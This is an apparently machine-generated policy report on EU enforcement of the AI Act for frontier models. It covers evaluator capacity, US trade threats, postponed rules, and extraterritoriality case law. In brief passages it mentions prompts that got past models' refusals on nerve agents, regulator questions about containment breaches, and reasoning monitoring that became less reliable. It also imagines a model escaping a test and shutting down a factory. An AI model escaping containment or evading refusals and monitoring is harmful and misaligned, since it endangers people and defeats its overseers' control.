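Test results are smaller and easier to steal. A report that a model helps with nerve agents might include the prompts that got past its refusals, or the model's answers. Attackers could use the prompts until the developer fixed the problem, and the answers might remain dangerous afterward.

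The Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about containment breaches, and a hacker could use complete replies to find where the companies' defences had failed. The Office therefore probably already holds other sensitive information, so the worry about secrecy applies even if it never obtains a model.

The code of practice asks developers to protect their weights against, at a minimum, insiders and a well-funded team of ten professionals. Article 78 does not specify which attackers the Commission must be able to stop. Unless the Commission sets itself an equally concrete standard, a developer could reasonably object that a copy of its weights in Brussels would have vaguer protection than the original.

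The European Commission has said little publicly about how it would protect what it obtains. In May, Regnier promised to take precautions with Mythos. The Commission otherwise relies on a 2023 regulation on the cybersecurity of EU bodies, and in its July action plan, it says these bodies can "lead by example" with the help of CERT-EU, their shared cybersecurity service. This general policy does not explain how officials would store a model.

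The cybersecurity record of EU bodies gives developers some reason for concern. In 2022 the European Court of Auditors, which examines the EU's finances and management, concluded that these bodies were not prepared for the level of threat they faced. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency announced that hackers had broken into its systems. The hackers had obtained documents about COVID-19 vaccines, some of which appeared online the following month. The agency said the hackers had altered some of the correspondence before publishing it.

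That case is relevant because the agency, like the AI Office, was a regulator holding companies' confidential files. But the agency runs its own systems, and the attack came before the 2023 regulation, so the case is only weak evidence about the Office's security today. Nobody appears to have reported a leak of AI developers' material from the Office itself.

The sensible response is to keep testing but take less material. Evaluators could leave the weights with the developer and keep the most dangerous outputs off ordinary office networks, though they would then depend more on the developer.

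### Hungary's plan for safety teams inside the developers

In October 2026 Hungary circulated a paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team, or FAST, of EU experts. They would work with developers during development and testing, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the development of a dangerous model, the Hungarian news site 444 reported. The evaluators would have security clearance, according to the Romanian site Calea Europeană. Developers would have to accept independent evaluators, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*.

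Placing evaluators at the companies would solve the problem of time better than any other proposal, because they would see a model months before its release. It could also help with secrecy, since the weights and the most sensitive results could stay with the developer. But it would worsen the shortage of experts. Placing two people at each of 15 companies would take 30 evaluators, nearly as many as the whole safety unit.

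A compulsory version would need new law. The AI Act lets the Commission restrict a model on the EU market, but does not let it station officials at a developer or stop a training run. Even a new EU law could not give European officials the right to enter offices in San Francisco. The EU could make their presence a condition of selling in Europe, but a developer could then keep its model off the European market.

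American consent would be necessary in practice. An order like the export-control directive of June could exclude European evaluators overnight.

A voluntary version is more realistic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, according to Martino Lena. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, welcomed similar proposals from Amodei but told the news agency MTI that voluntary promises were not enough. He has a point, since a company can send away evaluators it has invited. Still, the EU could ask Anthropic now to include Europeans among the evaluators, without waiting years for a law.

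### The Finnish and Estonian call for European evaluators

Finland and Estonia wrote to other EU governments before the leaders' meeting on AI in November. They wanted Europe to have an "independent capacity" to evaluate the most advanced models and their risks, Calea Europeană reported, citing Politico. They also asked for EU measures to deal with serious AI incidents and for investment in European frontier models.

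Their proposal addresses the shortage of expertise. If more Europeans could test frontier models, the Office would depend less on developers' results and on evaluators based abroad. The EU could fund such a centre without changing the AI Act, and it would not need American permission to hire staff or study models that anyone can download. For closed American models, the centre would still need either the developer's agreement or the Office's power under Article 92, and a US order could interfere with both.

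The Commission already plans something similar. In its July action plan, it promises a call for an EU evaluation capacity in 2027, which must cover cybersecurity. The new evaluators would test models and safeguards, warn of new risks, help developers follow the code, and support the Office's supervision. The last two roles could conflict, because a developer may be less open with evaluators if it expects their findings to lead to a fine. The Commission would therefore need to make clear what the evaluators report to the Office.

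### A public list of developers' judgements

Martino Lena's proposed list, which she calls a public taxonomy, would help the Office understand documents it already receives. The list could follow the stages of the code, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release.

She discusses OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra as well as the refusals in the model's tests. OpenAI reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, but released it anyway, treating its alignment (its training to behave as intended) as the main safeguard. More testing could show how much monitoring had deteriorated, but someone still had to decide how much was acceptable. With a common list, the Office could ask a company with unusually permissive choices to justify them.

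The list would take few resources, and a small staff could use it to decide where to look more closely. But it would not expose a false answer or give the Office access to a model for testing. Companies might also learn to write polished justifications for decisions they made for commercial reasons.

Adding the list to the code would not require new legislation or approval from Washington, though Meta could remain outside the code. Before the code's next revision, the Office could publish a first version of the list based on public documents and use requests for information to ask any provider the relevant questions, as long as it needed the answers to assess compliance.

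## What has the US government objected to, and has the EU given way?

American officials have objected to the EU's digital rules since early 2025, and have threatened tariffs, trade investigations and visa bans. Most of their complaints concern two laws that the AI Office does not enforce. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to deal with illegal and harmful content. The Digital Markets Act limits how the largest platforms can treat their competitors and customers. Politicians often fail to distinguish these laws from the AI Act, so the table shows the main subject of each statement.

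| Date | Statement or action | Main subject | AI Act's rules for models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2025 | Vice President Vance's speech in Paris | Platform rules and AI regulation | Only in general terms |
| 21 February 2025 | President Trump's memorandum on foreign regulation | Digital taxes, platform rules and fines | Not named |
| April 2025 | US mission's letter to the Commission | Draft code of practice | Yes |
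| 21 August 2025 | EU-US joint statement | Trade, including digital barriers | Not named |
| December 2025 | Trade representative's threat | Treatment of American service companies | Not named |
| December 2025 | Visa bans on five Europeans | Online speech | No |
| March 2026 | Ambassador Puzder's warning | Regulation and fines for technology companies | Not named |
| 24 July 2026 | Trump's reaction to a fine on Google | Digital Markets Act | No |

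### Objections to the AI rules

Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*. He was more specific in criticizing the Digital Services Act, which he accused of "policing so-called misinformation". Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* (2025) describes the speech as an attack on both platform and AI rules.

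In spring 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments about the draft code of practice, calling it "excessively burdensome", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*.

Accounts differ on what the mission wanted. Agence Europe says it wanted the code withdrawn. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) says the mission opposed adopting the code in its current form, which would leave room for a revised version. The milder account is probably right, because Agence Europe was relying on Bloomberg, and Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025) also refers to the code's current form. A leading AI scientist advised the drafters to treat the letter as helpful suggestions, according to MLex's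 *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful*.

American businesses had raised similar objections before Trump took office. Heiber and Torres (2024), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called the draft code "deeply flawed" in December 2024. They thought it went beyond the AI Act and put a disproportionate burden on American companies. They also thought it raised concerns about information security and intellectual property. Meta gave a similar reason for refusing to sign the final code.

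Criticism of the Act has continued since the AI Office's powers began. In *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that compliance costs and possible fines could deter American investment in AI and make it harder for the United States to stay ahead of China. Nagrath wants Europe to simplify its rules and cooperate more closely with the US government. The costs may be modest for some leading developers, however. When OpenAI signed the code, it said the code reinforced safety measures it had already adopted.

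It is unclear whether the US government has objected to the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Such an objection would be awkward, since the US Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed the same two companies about AI safety incidents. In October 2026, the American ambassador warned the EU of consequences, but that dispute was over SpaceX's access to European radio frequencies, according to the Lithuanian news site 15min.

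### Objections to platform rules, taxes and fines

Ten days after Vance's speech, Trump turned the complaints into a general policy. He promised tariffs and other measures against certain foreign taxes, fines and regulations in a memorandum dated 21 February (Federal Register, 2025), *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (White House, 2025). These included burdens that were "discriminatory" or "disproportionate", or that aimed to take large sums of money or intellectual property from American companies.

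Much of the memorandum concerns digital services taxes, which some countries charge on large technology companies' local revenue. Trump also told officials to investigate whether European policies encouraged companies to restrict free speech, and to set up a process for American businesses to report foreign rules that harmed them.

In the memorandum, Trump objected to foreign rules that could make a company "jeopardize its intellectual property" and to exposing sensitive information to "potentially hostile foreign regulators". He did not mention the AI Act, but the US government could raise both objections without a new policy if the AI Office demanded a model's weights or source code.

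The threats became more specific in December 2025. That month the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million, The Jakarta Post (2025) reported. The office of the US trade representative then accused the EU of discriminating against American service companies through "lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives", according to TechInformed. It threatened fees or restrictions on European companies in the United States and named DHL, Siemens, Spotify and Mistral among the possible targets, according to Fortune (2025). Mistral was an odd choice, at least as far as the AI Act is concerned, because it must follow the same rules for general-purpose models as OpenAI.

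In March 2026 Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, told the broadcaster CNBC that Europe would need American data centres, data and AI hardware. He said it could not expect to join the AI economy if it over-regulated and heavily fined the companies that could supply them, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr.

Liberal.gr lists this objection, which sounds like one to the AI Act, alongside recent cases that fall under platform or competition law. They include a plan to make Meta reverse its policy on AI in WhatsApp, which is a competition case even though it concerns AI.

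Carrying out the threat could also hurt the United States. In the 2025 joint statement, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. If the US government withheld the chips, American manufacturers would lose those sales.

The argument intensified again on 23 July 2026, when the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Of that, €460 million was for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million was for stopping app developers from steering users to cheaper offers outside the Google Play store, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says EU to pay ‘very big price’ for Google fine*.

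Stanciuc (2026) reported on 21 July, in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, that US lawmakers were urging Trump to open a trade investigation into the two platform laws. On 24 July, Trump accused the EU of "ROBBING" American companies and said he would start an investigation immediately. He also expected a "substantial" tariff. The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said he wanted a dialogue about the Digital Markets Act, but that this "can only take place during a ceasefire", according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens EU with trade probe over fines against US tech giants*.

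The Google fine was unrelated to general-purpose models. The two disputes are easy to confuse because the AI Office's enforcement powers began nine days after Trump's post.

### What the EU promised in the trade deal

In August 2025 the EU and the United States agreed on the outline of a trade deal. The United States would charge a 15% tariff on most European goods, or its ordinary rate where that was higher. Both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", according to the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025).

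The EU's one definite concession on digital regulation was a promise not to adopt network usage fees, which would make companies such as Netflix pay telecoms operators for the traffic they generate. Trump had complained about such fees in his February memorandum.

The EU conceded more on environmental and corporate rules. The Commission promised additional flexibility in its carbon border charge, and the EU agreed to propose changes to its rules on companies' responsibility for harm in their supply chains. The joint statement names these laws but not the AI Act, the Digital Services Act or the Digital Markets Act. PYMNTS's *EU Tech Regs Survive, For Now, in Trade Agreement With US* (2025) called the omission of the two platform laws a win for the EU, at least for now.

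The two sides disagreed about what the promise on digital barriers meant. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said the digital laws had been "kept out of the trade talks", according to Brussels Signal (2025), but an American negotiator said the EU had "agreed to address these barriers", according to Brussels Report. Brussels Signal also cites a Financial Times report that disagreement over these laws had helped delay the statement.

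The word "unjustified" allows the Commission to say that its laws are justified and therefore outside the promise, while the US government can say that they are the barriers it meant. Šefčovič also left open the possibility of discussing the subject later.

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later suggested that the United States would lower its tariffs on European steel and aluminium if the EU made its technology rules more "balanced", according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr.

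### How the American threats work

*Tariffs* are taxes that importers pay on foreign goods. The threat of a tariff on European cars might lead carmakers and their governments to urge the Commission to relax its digital rules, even though the tariff would not directly hurt the AI Office.

*Section 301* of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US trade representative investigate foreign practices that may be unfair or discriminatory, and respond with tariffs. The government can also impose fees and other restrictions on services, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025). This option matters for companies such as Spotify and Mistral, because tariffs on goods would barely affect them.

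An investigation can take more than eight months. The trade representative opened one into excess manufacturing capacity in the EU and other economies on 11 March 2026, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!*. He issued his findings on 25 November, and hearings on the proposed tariffs are due to start on 25 January 2027. If an investigation into the technology fines had begun on the day of Trump's post and taken as long, its findings would come in April 2027. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* reported that Trump promised to start it "immediately", but it is unclear whether the trade representative has formally opened it.

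The November proposal includes an additional tariff of up to 15% on EU goods. It concerns manufacturing, so it is not the digital retaliation that Trump threatened. However, the United States could impose an alternative rate of 20% if it found consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory. The US government could try to justify that rate by arguing that the EU had broken its promise on digital barriers, but that argument would be open to the objection that the investigation was about manufacturing.

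Section 301 became more important after February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down tariffs that the administration had imposed under an emergency-powers law. The government now relies more on investigations with hearings and published findings.

*Visa bans* put pressure on individuals. In *Announcement of a Visa Restriction Policy Targeting Foreign Nationals Who Censor Americans* (May 2025), US secretary of state Rubio accused foreign officials of censoring American companies and citizens without authority. In December he imposed bans on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and four campaigners against disinformation. He accused European "ideologues" of coercing American platforms, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Sanctions Former EU Official, Others in Swipe at Europe* (2025).

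Breton had also praised the AI Act when Parliament approved it in 2024, but the State Department was protesting against European regulation of social media, according to Bahgat (2025) in *US bans ex-EU commissioner, others over social media rules*. Nolan (2025) also connects the bans to the Digital Services Act in *Trump administration bars 5 prominent Europeans from the U.S*.

*US Imposes Visa Bans on Five Europeans* (Abdullahi, 2025) reports that the State Department said it could add more names if others did not "reverse course". A ban on AI Office staff could stop them from visiting a developer in San Francisco. It would be hard to accuse the Office of censorship for testing whether a model helps with nerve agents, but easier to do so for its work on harmful manipulation.

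### The White House pledge

The US government has also sought voluntary promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, executives from companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House pledge to keep their AI under control. The pledge has no legal force, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026).

The EU's code of practice is also voluntary, but the AI Act's duties and fines apply whether or not a company signs it. The US government could not fine OpenAI simply for breaking the pledge, although the same conduct might break an American law.

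A company can take part in both arrangements. In October, after OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the pledge, Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had demanded information from them.

Even with the pledge, the US government still restricts AI developers. Its June export-control directive made Anthropic switch off two models for every customer, a harsher step than any the AI Office is known to have taken. The administration will control AI companies when it sees a threat to national security, but it has objected to Europe controlling them through detailed general rules.

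### Which AI rules the EU postponed

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 gave companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk AI systems. Software that screens job applicants, for example, must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as some medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

The duties of general-purpose model providers stayed the same, and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on the original date. If a Spanish recruitment tool uses an American model, the AI Office can already demand information about the model, but the tool's maker does not have to meet the high-risk rules until December 2027.

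The amendment also made parts of the law stricter. It gave the AI Office more systems to supervise and banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security. In January the Commission had opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into such images made with Grok, Musk's chatbot. The EU probably would not have added a ban that could affect an American company so directly if its main aim had been to please Washington.

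### Why the EU postponed them

When the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, its main explanation was that technical standards were not ready. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate enough for their purpose, but it does not specify exactly how the maker of a recruitment tool, for example, should measure accuracy. Standards are supposed to fill in such details, but the European bodies writing them had fallen behind.

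This explanation fits which rules were delayed. Developers of general-purpose models had a code of practice to follow before their duties began, so they did not have to wait for the missing standards. But the lack of standards does not fully explain why companies got so much extra time, because the Commission could have written temporary specifications itself or proposed a shorter delay.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, published an open letter asking for a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Regnier publicly ruled out a pause, but about four months later the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems.

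The Commission also had its own political reasons to relax some rules. At the Paris summit where Vance spoke, Ursula von der Leyen said AI had to be safe but promised to "cut red tape", according to the Daily Herald. Bram Vranken, a researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, said the Commission's "obsession" with simplification and competitiveness encouraged lobbying by large technology companies.

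American pressure could have contributed to the postponement, since the Commission proposed it three months after promising to address digital trade barriers. But the US mission had attacked the code for general-purpose models, and the EU left the rules for those models in place. It postponed other rules, which many European manufacturers also found difficult.

The postponement also benefited American companies. Nagrath writes that the Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, and that American companies are the EU's leading suppliers of both models and systems. The US government therefore had reason to welcome the postponement, even if it did not cause it.

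The EU probably decided which rules to postpone mainly by looking at which standards were missing. European lobbying helped make a long delay politically acceptable. American pressure may have strengthened the case for simplification, but no public evidence shows that it was decisive. Private trade talks could have mattered more than the public record suggests.

### Did pressure weaken the code of practice?

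American influence on the code is more plausible. The Commission received the US mission's letter shortly before 2 May 2025, the planned publication date, and published the code about ten weeks late. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* mentions the letter alongside many other criticisms and intense lobbying by technology companies.

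The final code had six fewer commitments than the March draft. Google said the final version came "closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals" than the first. The lower count is weak evidence of a retreat, though, because the drafters could have combined commitments without removing their requirements.

Developers also had more direct influence on the text than the US government did. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, another campaign group, found that developers, including 15 American technology companies, had attended special workshops with the experts leading the drafting. Civil society groups, publishers and small companies were mostly limited to clicking on emojis to support questions in workshops.

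Regnier rejected the claim of favouritism and said all participants had the same opportunity to take part. But Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) also complained of privileged access for leading American companies that wanted a weaker code.

In May 2025 an EU official told Kroet that American companies were still "very proactive" and did not seem to be "pulling back because of a change in the administration". The companies kept discussing the details while their government attacked the draft, so it is hard to separate the effects of government pressure from those of ordinary lobbying.

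European lawmakers were pushing for stricter rules. In March they wrote to the Commission about the draft, and Marietje Schaake, one of the experts writing it, acknowledged their letter's strong wording about the law's scope, according to Fortune (2025).

The final code still called for outside evaluators and deadlines for reporting incidents, and the Commission approved it as an official way to show compliance. The mission therefore failed if it wanted the whole code withdrawn. It may have obtained some particular changes, but outsiders cannot tell which changes came from the letter.

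### Are the rules open to negotiation?

In its public statements, the Commission has generally refused to give way. In early 2025 its competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, said the EU "cannot transact on human rights [or] democracy and values", Fortune reported. When the trade representative threatened European companies that December, a Commission spokesperson replied that the EU's technology rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies", according to TechInformed. In October 2026 Virkkunen said the Commission would take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the AI Act, Bot Mutiny reported.

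The EU may find it hard to keep to these statements, since the 2025 trade deal shows that it can bargain over its laws, even ones it has already adopted. But the Commission has also fined American companies despite the threats. It fined Google several months after the trade representative threatened retaliation. A month after Trump promised a tariff over that fine, the AI Office sent its first requests for information, which according to Mätzler was only three weeks after its powers began.

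Even without changing the AI Act, the Commission could still give way by enforcing it gently. Before August, researchers and civil society groups urged von der Leyen and Virkkunen to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the rules would lose credibility if the Commission never imposed penalties where appropriate, according to Soares. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped organise the appeal, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

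By early December, the AI Office's only publicly known action was to send requests for information. Fear of American retaliation could explain this caution, but so could a small staff and the need to gather evidence before opening a case. The decision on formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic will be better evidence of whether the EU has given way. Bloomberg's sources expect the decision in December or January, while the United States prepares for hearings on new tariffs against the EU.

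## Is the charge of extraterritorial overreach sound?

A law is extraterritorial if it governs conduct outside the territory of the state that made it. Critics accuse the AI Act of doing this to American developers, and their charge combines four claims:

- The Act governs how companies build models in the United States.
- It bases fines on worldwide turnover, including sales that have nothing to do with AI or Europe.
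- Developers sell the same model everywhere, so EU rules end up binding everyone.
- Most of the burden falls on American firms.

The charge is weak when a developer sells its model in Europe, but much stronger when the Commission claims authority over a model that nobody in Europe can buy.

### Do the figures hold up?

Nagrath makes the most detailed recent case against the Act. Several of her figures need correcting or show less than they seem to:

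| Figure in Nagrath's paper | Problem |
|---|---|
| Fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover | This maximum is for prohibited AI practices. For large model providers it is 3% |
| Microsoft's AI business brings in $13 billion of its $281.7 billion revenue | The share is 4.6%, which fits her "less than 5 percent", but the $13 billion dates from January 2025 |
| Of 12 developers with models above 10²⁵ operations, 7 are American and 1 is European | The other four are from elsewhere, so five of the 12 are not American |
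| The United States produced 40 foundation models and Europe 3 | The figures count where models come from, not which ones are on sale in the EU |
| American chatbots get over 95% of European chatbot traffic | Traffic shows who leads the market, not what compliance costs |

The error about fines affects her warning that a fine could be far larger than the revenue from the AI product involved. At 7%, Microsoft's maximum would be about $19.7 billion, well above its $13 billion in AI revenue. At the correct rate of 3%, which Stan also gives, it would be about $8.5 billion. That could still exceed what Microsoft earns from a single model in Europe.

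Nagrath does not estimate the cost of compliance itself. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) told the US trade representative that the AI Act and several other EU laws each cost, or probably will cost, major American technology firms over $100 million a year. ICLE was arguing that these laws are trade barriers, so its estimate should be treated with some caution. Even if it is right, $100 million is about 0.04% of Microsoft's revenue, though it would matter much more to a smaller developer.

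### A condition of sale or a command to act abroad?

The Act does affect work in the United States. To sell a powerful model in Europe, OpenAI has to record how it trained the model, test it for dangerous abilities and protect its weights. OpenAI's engineers do much of this in California.

But these duties are conditions for selling in the EU, and a developer that keeps its model off the EU market generally avoids them. Governments often set such conditions for imports. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, inspects foreign factories that make medicines for Americans and can refuse imports from those that refuse inspection. The AI Office's power to test an American model on sale in the EU is similar.

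A command to act abroad would apply even to a company that sold nothing in the regulator's market. Some of the Act's rules for AI systems come closer to this, because they cover foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. Mondaq's *U.S. Companies Face EU AI Act's Possible August 2026 Compliance Deadline* gives the example of a foreign employer that uses AI to screen job applicants in Europe. The employer may have no European customers, but its decisions affect people there.

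The rules for models have no such clause, but the Commission's broad view of when duties begin could have a similar result. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that a company uses only internally. She quotes OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack, which found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". If the Commission fined OpenAI over that model, it would have to show that the model counted as being on the EU market even though OpenAI had not sold it there, for example because it shared a training run with a model already on sale. The Commission could not answer the charge of overreach by saying that OpenAI had chosen to sell the model in Europe.

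### The copyright rule

Critics' best example from the Act's text is the duty to have a copyright policy, which Recital 106 extends to copying done in countries with laxer rules (*Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2024).

Copyright law is usually territorial, meaning that each country's law governs copying done there. Sookman (2024), writing about a draft of the Act, noted that copying in the United States would not normally infringe the copyright laws of EU countries. Copyright experts told him the recital could raise questions under international treaties and *comity*, the respect that countries' courts and authorities show for each other's laws and interests.

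Suppose a developer in Oregon copies articles to train a model, and they come from a French newspaper that has opted out of AI training. American law might allow the copying. If the developer then sells the model in France without a policy for respecting opt-outs, the Commission can fine the developer under the AI Act. That does not mean the newspaper can sue under French copyright law for the copying in Oregon. Article 53 requires a policy but does not expressly extend the newspaper's copyright to the United States, and a recital cannot do so by itself.

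The policy can still change what happens in Oregon, even though the legal duty depends on selling in Europe. To respect the opt-out, the developer has to leave the articles out of the training data. It cannot easily put them back for American customers without training a second model, so the EU's rule affects the American version too.

Some European lawmakers want to go further. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) describes a European Parliament report that calls for EU law to cover the use of European content even when training takes place elsewhere. Models that did not comply would be "barred" from the EU market. The proposal has no legal force, and it is uncertain whether such a ban would comply with World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property. Britain's competition regulator was more cautious, limiting its 2026 rules on crediting publishers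 to AI services shown to users in the UK.

### What courts have said about conduct abroad

Under the *effects doctrine*, a state may regulate conduct abroad that has serious enough effects at home. American courts have long accepted this in competition law, and EU courts took longer to adopt it. Lawyers disagree about whether the doctrine is a general rule of international law.

A leading EU case on extraterritorial jurisdiction is the European Court of Justice's *Ahlström v Commission* (1988), usually called *Wood Pulp*. The Commission had fined wood pulp producers from countries including Finland, Canada and the United States for coordinating prices. The producers argued that the European Community, the EU's predecessor, could not punish agreements made outside its territory merely because they had economic effects within it.

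The Court avoided the question of effects. It distinguished making the agreement from carrying it out, and ruled that "the decisive factor is therefore the place where it is implemented". If the place where the agreement was made had been decisive, companies could have escaped the law by meeting abroad. The producers had sold pulp to European buyers at coordinated prices, so they had carried out the agreement in Europe, whether or not they had offices there.

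In a later merger case, summarised in Unijuris' *Gencor Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* (2014), the court read *Wood Pulp* as requiring only a sale within the Community, wherever the company's suppliers and factories were.

The European Court of Justice accepted an effects test in *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017). The Commission had fined Intel €1.06 billion for trying to shut out its rival AMD, partly through agreements with the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. Intel objected that those agreements concerned processors for delivery in China and that it sold Lenovo nothing in Europe.

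The European Court of Justice ruled that EU competition law can apply to conduct abroad if it is foreseeable that the conduct will have an "immediate and substantial effect" in the EU, and that probable effects are enough. It also looked at Intel's strategy as a whole, which was to keep Lenovo laptops with AMD processors off the market everywhere, including in Europe. The Court sent the case back to the lower court because that court had not properly examined whether Intel's rebates could restrict competition, but it rejected Intel's argument about jurisdiction.

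American law has a similar rule, with a limit. The U.S. Supreme Court case *F. Hoffmann-La Roche Ltd. v. Empagran S.A.* (2004) involved vitamin makers that had fixed prices around the world. The Court said that an American buyer could sue in the United States over the higher prices there, but that a buyer in Ecuador could not if its harm was independent of the harm in America. The justices saw little reason for American law to interfere with another country's regulation of its own market when the claim did not depend on harm to Americans.

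### Applying the cases to AI models

These cases all concern competition law, and no court has yet applied them to the AI Act's rules for models. But *Wood Pulp* strongly supports the Act's basic scheme. A company that sells API access to customers in Paris is doing business in the EU, just as the pulp producers were. Under that reasoning, the EU does not need the effects doctrine to regulate the sale of the model.

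The Commission might need the effects doctrine to regulate a model that its developer never sold in Europe. If a Texan company's model escaped during a test and shut down a factory in Stuttgart, the effect would probably be immediate and substantial. The company could still argue that the escape was not foreseeable, and the Commission would look for earlier warnings in the company's records. Even if the Commission won that argument, it would still have to show that the AI Act covers such an accident, because the doctrine only determines whether international law allows the EU to regulate it.

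The Hugging Face case looks weaker under the effects doctrine, for which the Commission would need evidence of substantial effects in the EU. Hugging Face is an American company, and it found no effect on other customers' models or datasets. The need for such evidence may be one reason the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether their incidents had affected Europe.

*Empagran* suggests a limit that the Commission would be wise to respect. Suppose a chatbot's advice causes a death in Ohio, and its developer sells the same model in Germany. The Commission has good reason to want to know about the death, because the model could give a German user the same advice. But an EU fine meant to punish the harm in Ohio would be much harder to justify, since American authorities can deal with that harm themselves.

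### Washington's own rules reach abroad

The United States also regulates conduct outside its borders. Its export-control directive of June 2026 required a licence for foreigners anywhere to access Anthropic's strongest models. According to Mayer Brown, it also covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Under such rules, a company in Paris could need US government permission to pass a controlled item to another company in Paris.

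Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying this legal basis to every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. The AI Act, by comparison, has a fairly clear link to Europe when a developer sells a model there.

The American rules don't prove that the EU's are justified, because both governments could be overreaching. The US government can argue that keeping dangerous technology from hostile intelligence services is more urgent than checking a company's paperwork. But it cannot consistently claim that regulating conduct abroad is illegitimate in principle while doing so itself. The disagreement is about how closely the conduct must be linked to the government regulating it, and how much the rules may interfere with another country's policies.

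### Fines based on worldwide turnover

The Commission can fine a company under the AI Act only after finding an infringement of EU law. The company's worldwide turnover limits the size of that fine but does not make the Act apply to worldwide conduct. EU competition law works the same way, with a higher maximum of 10% of turnover.

There are practical reasons for using the worldwide figure. Companies can record sales in different countries, and a fine based only on European AI revenue might be too small to deter a company the size of Google. A developer could decide that paying such a fine was cheaper than running the safety tests.

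Nagrath is right, however, that this method treats companies with AI businesses of the same size differently. A developer that earns €10 billion a year from AI and has no other business would face a maximum fine of €300 million. A developer with the same AI revenue that also sells office software and has a total turnover of €250 billion would face a maximum of €7.5 billion, 25 times as much for the same infringement.

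The second company may need a larger fine to deter it, but not necessarily one 25 times larger. The Commission can correct for this because fines must be proportionate to the infringement. Since it has not yet fined a model provider under the Act, nobody knows how far it will do so.

### Do EU rules spread to the rest of the world?

Training a leading model is very expensive, so a developer has good reason to sell the same one everywhere. An American customer may use a model that the developer tested to meet EU rules. That customer has no duties under the Act, but the rules may still have changed the product.

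How much the EU's rules change a model for users outside Europe depends on the duty. A developer can write documents for the AI Office without altering the model, and it can add a filter that applies only to users in Europe. But removing a newspaper's articles from the training data affects everyone who uses the model.

Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes several kinds of "Brussels effect", the name for the influence of EU rules beyond Europe. These include the direct application of EU law to foreign companies and the copying of EU law by foreign legislatures. Only direct application could be an overreach by the EU, because if Chile, for example, adopts similar rules, it does so by its own choice.

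Companies can also choose to follow EU rules worldwide. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* cites Thomson Reuters Foundation data on almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mention the AI Act in their public disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, most often in the United States.

Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) makes the stronger claim that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. But a headquarters outside the EU does not show that a company is complying voluntarily. OpenAI, for example, is based outside the EU and still has duties under the Act. A company may also mention the Act only as a business risk, without changing its practices.

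It is also hard to tell how much of their testing the leading developers do because of the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic follow the code of practice, but both had safety procedures before it existed, and California's SB 53 now requires some similar work.

Some companies have instead kept products out of Europe or launched them there later. In June 2024 Apple delayed several AI features in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act. The following month Meta said it would withhold a model that could process images as well as text, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. Both decisions came before the AI Act's duties for models began, so they are poor evidence of the effect of those duties. But they do show that even very large companies can choose not to sell the same product everywhere.

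The Brussels Times reports that some American companies responded to earlier EU laws by changing only their European services, but it does not name them. Changing a website's settings for Europe alone is easier than changing a model's training data for Europe alone.

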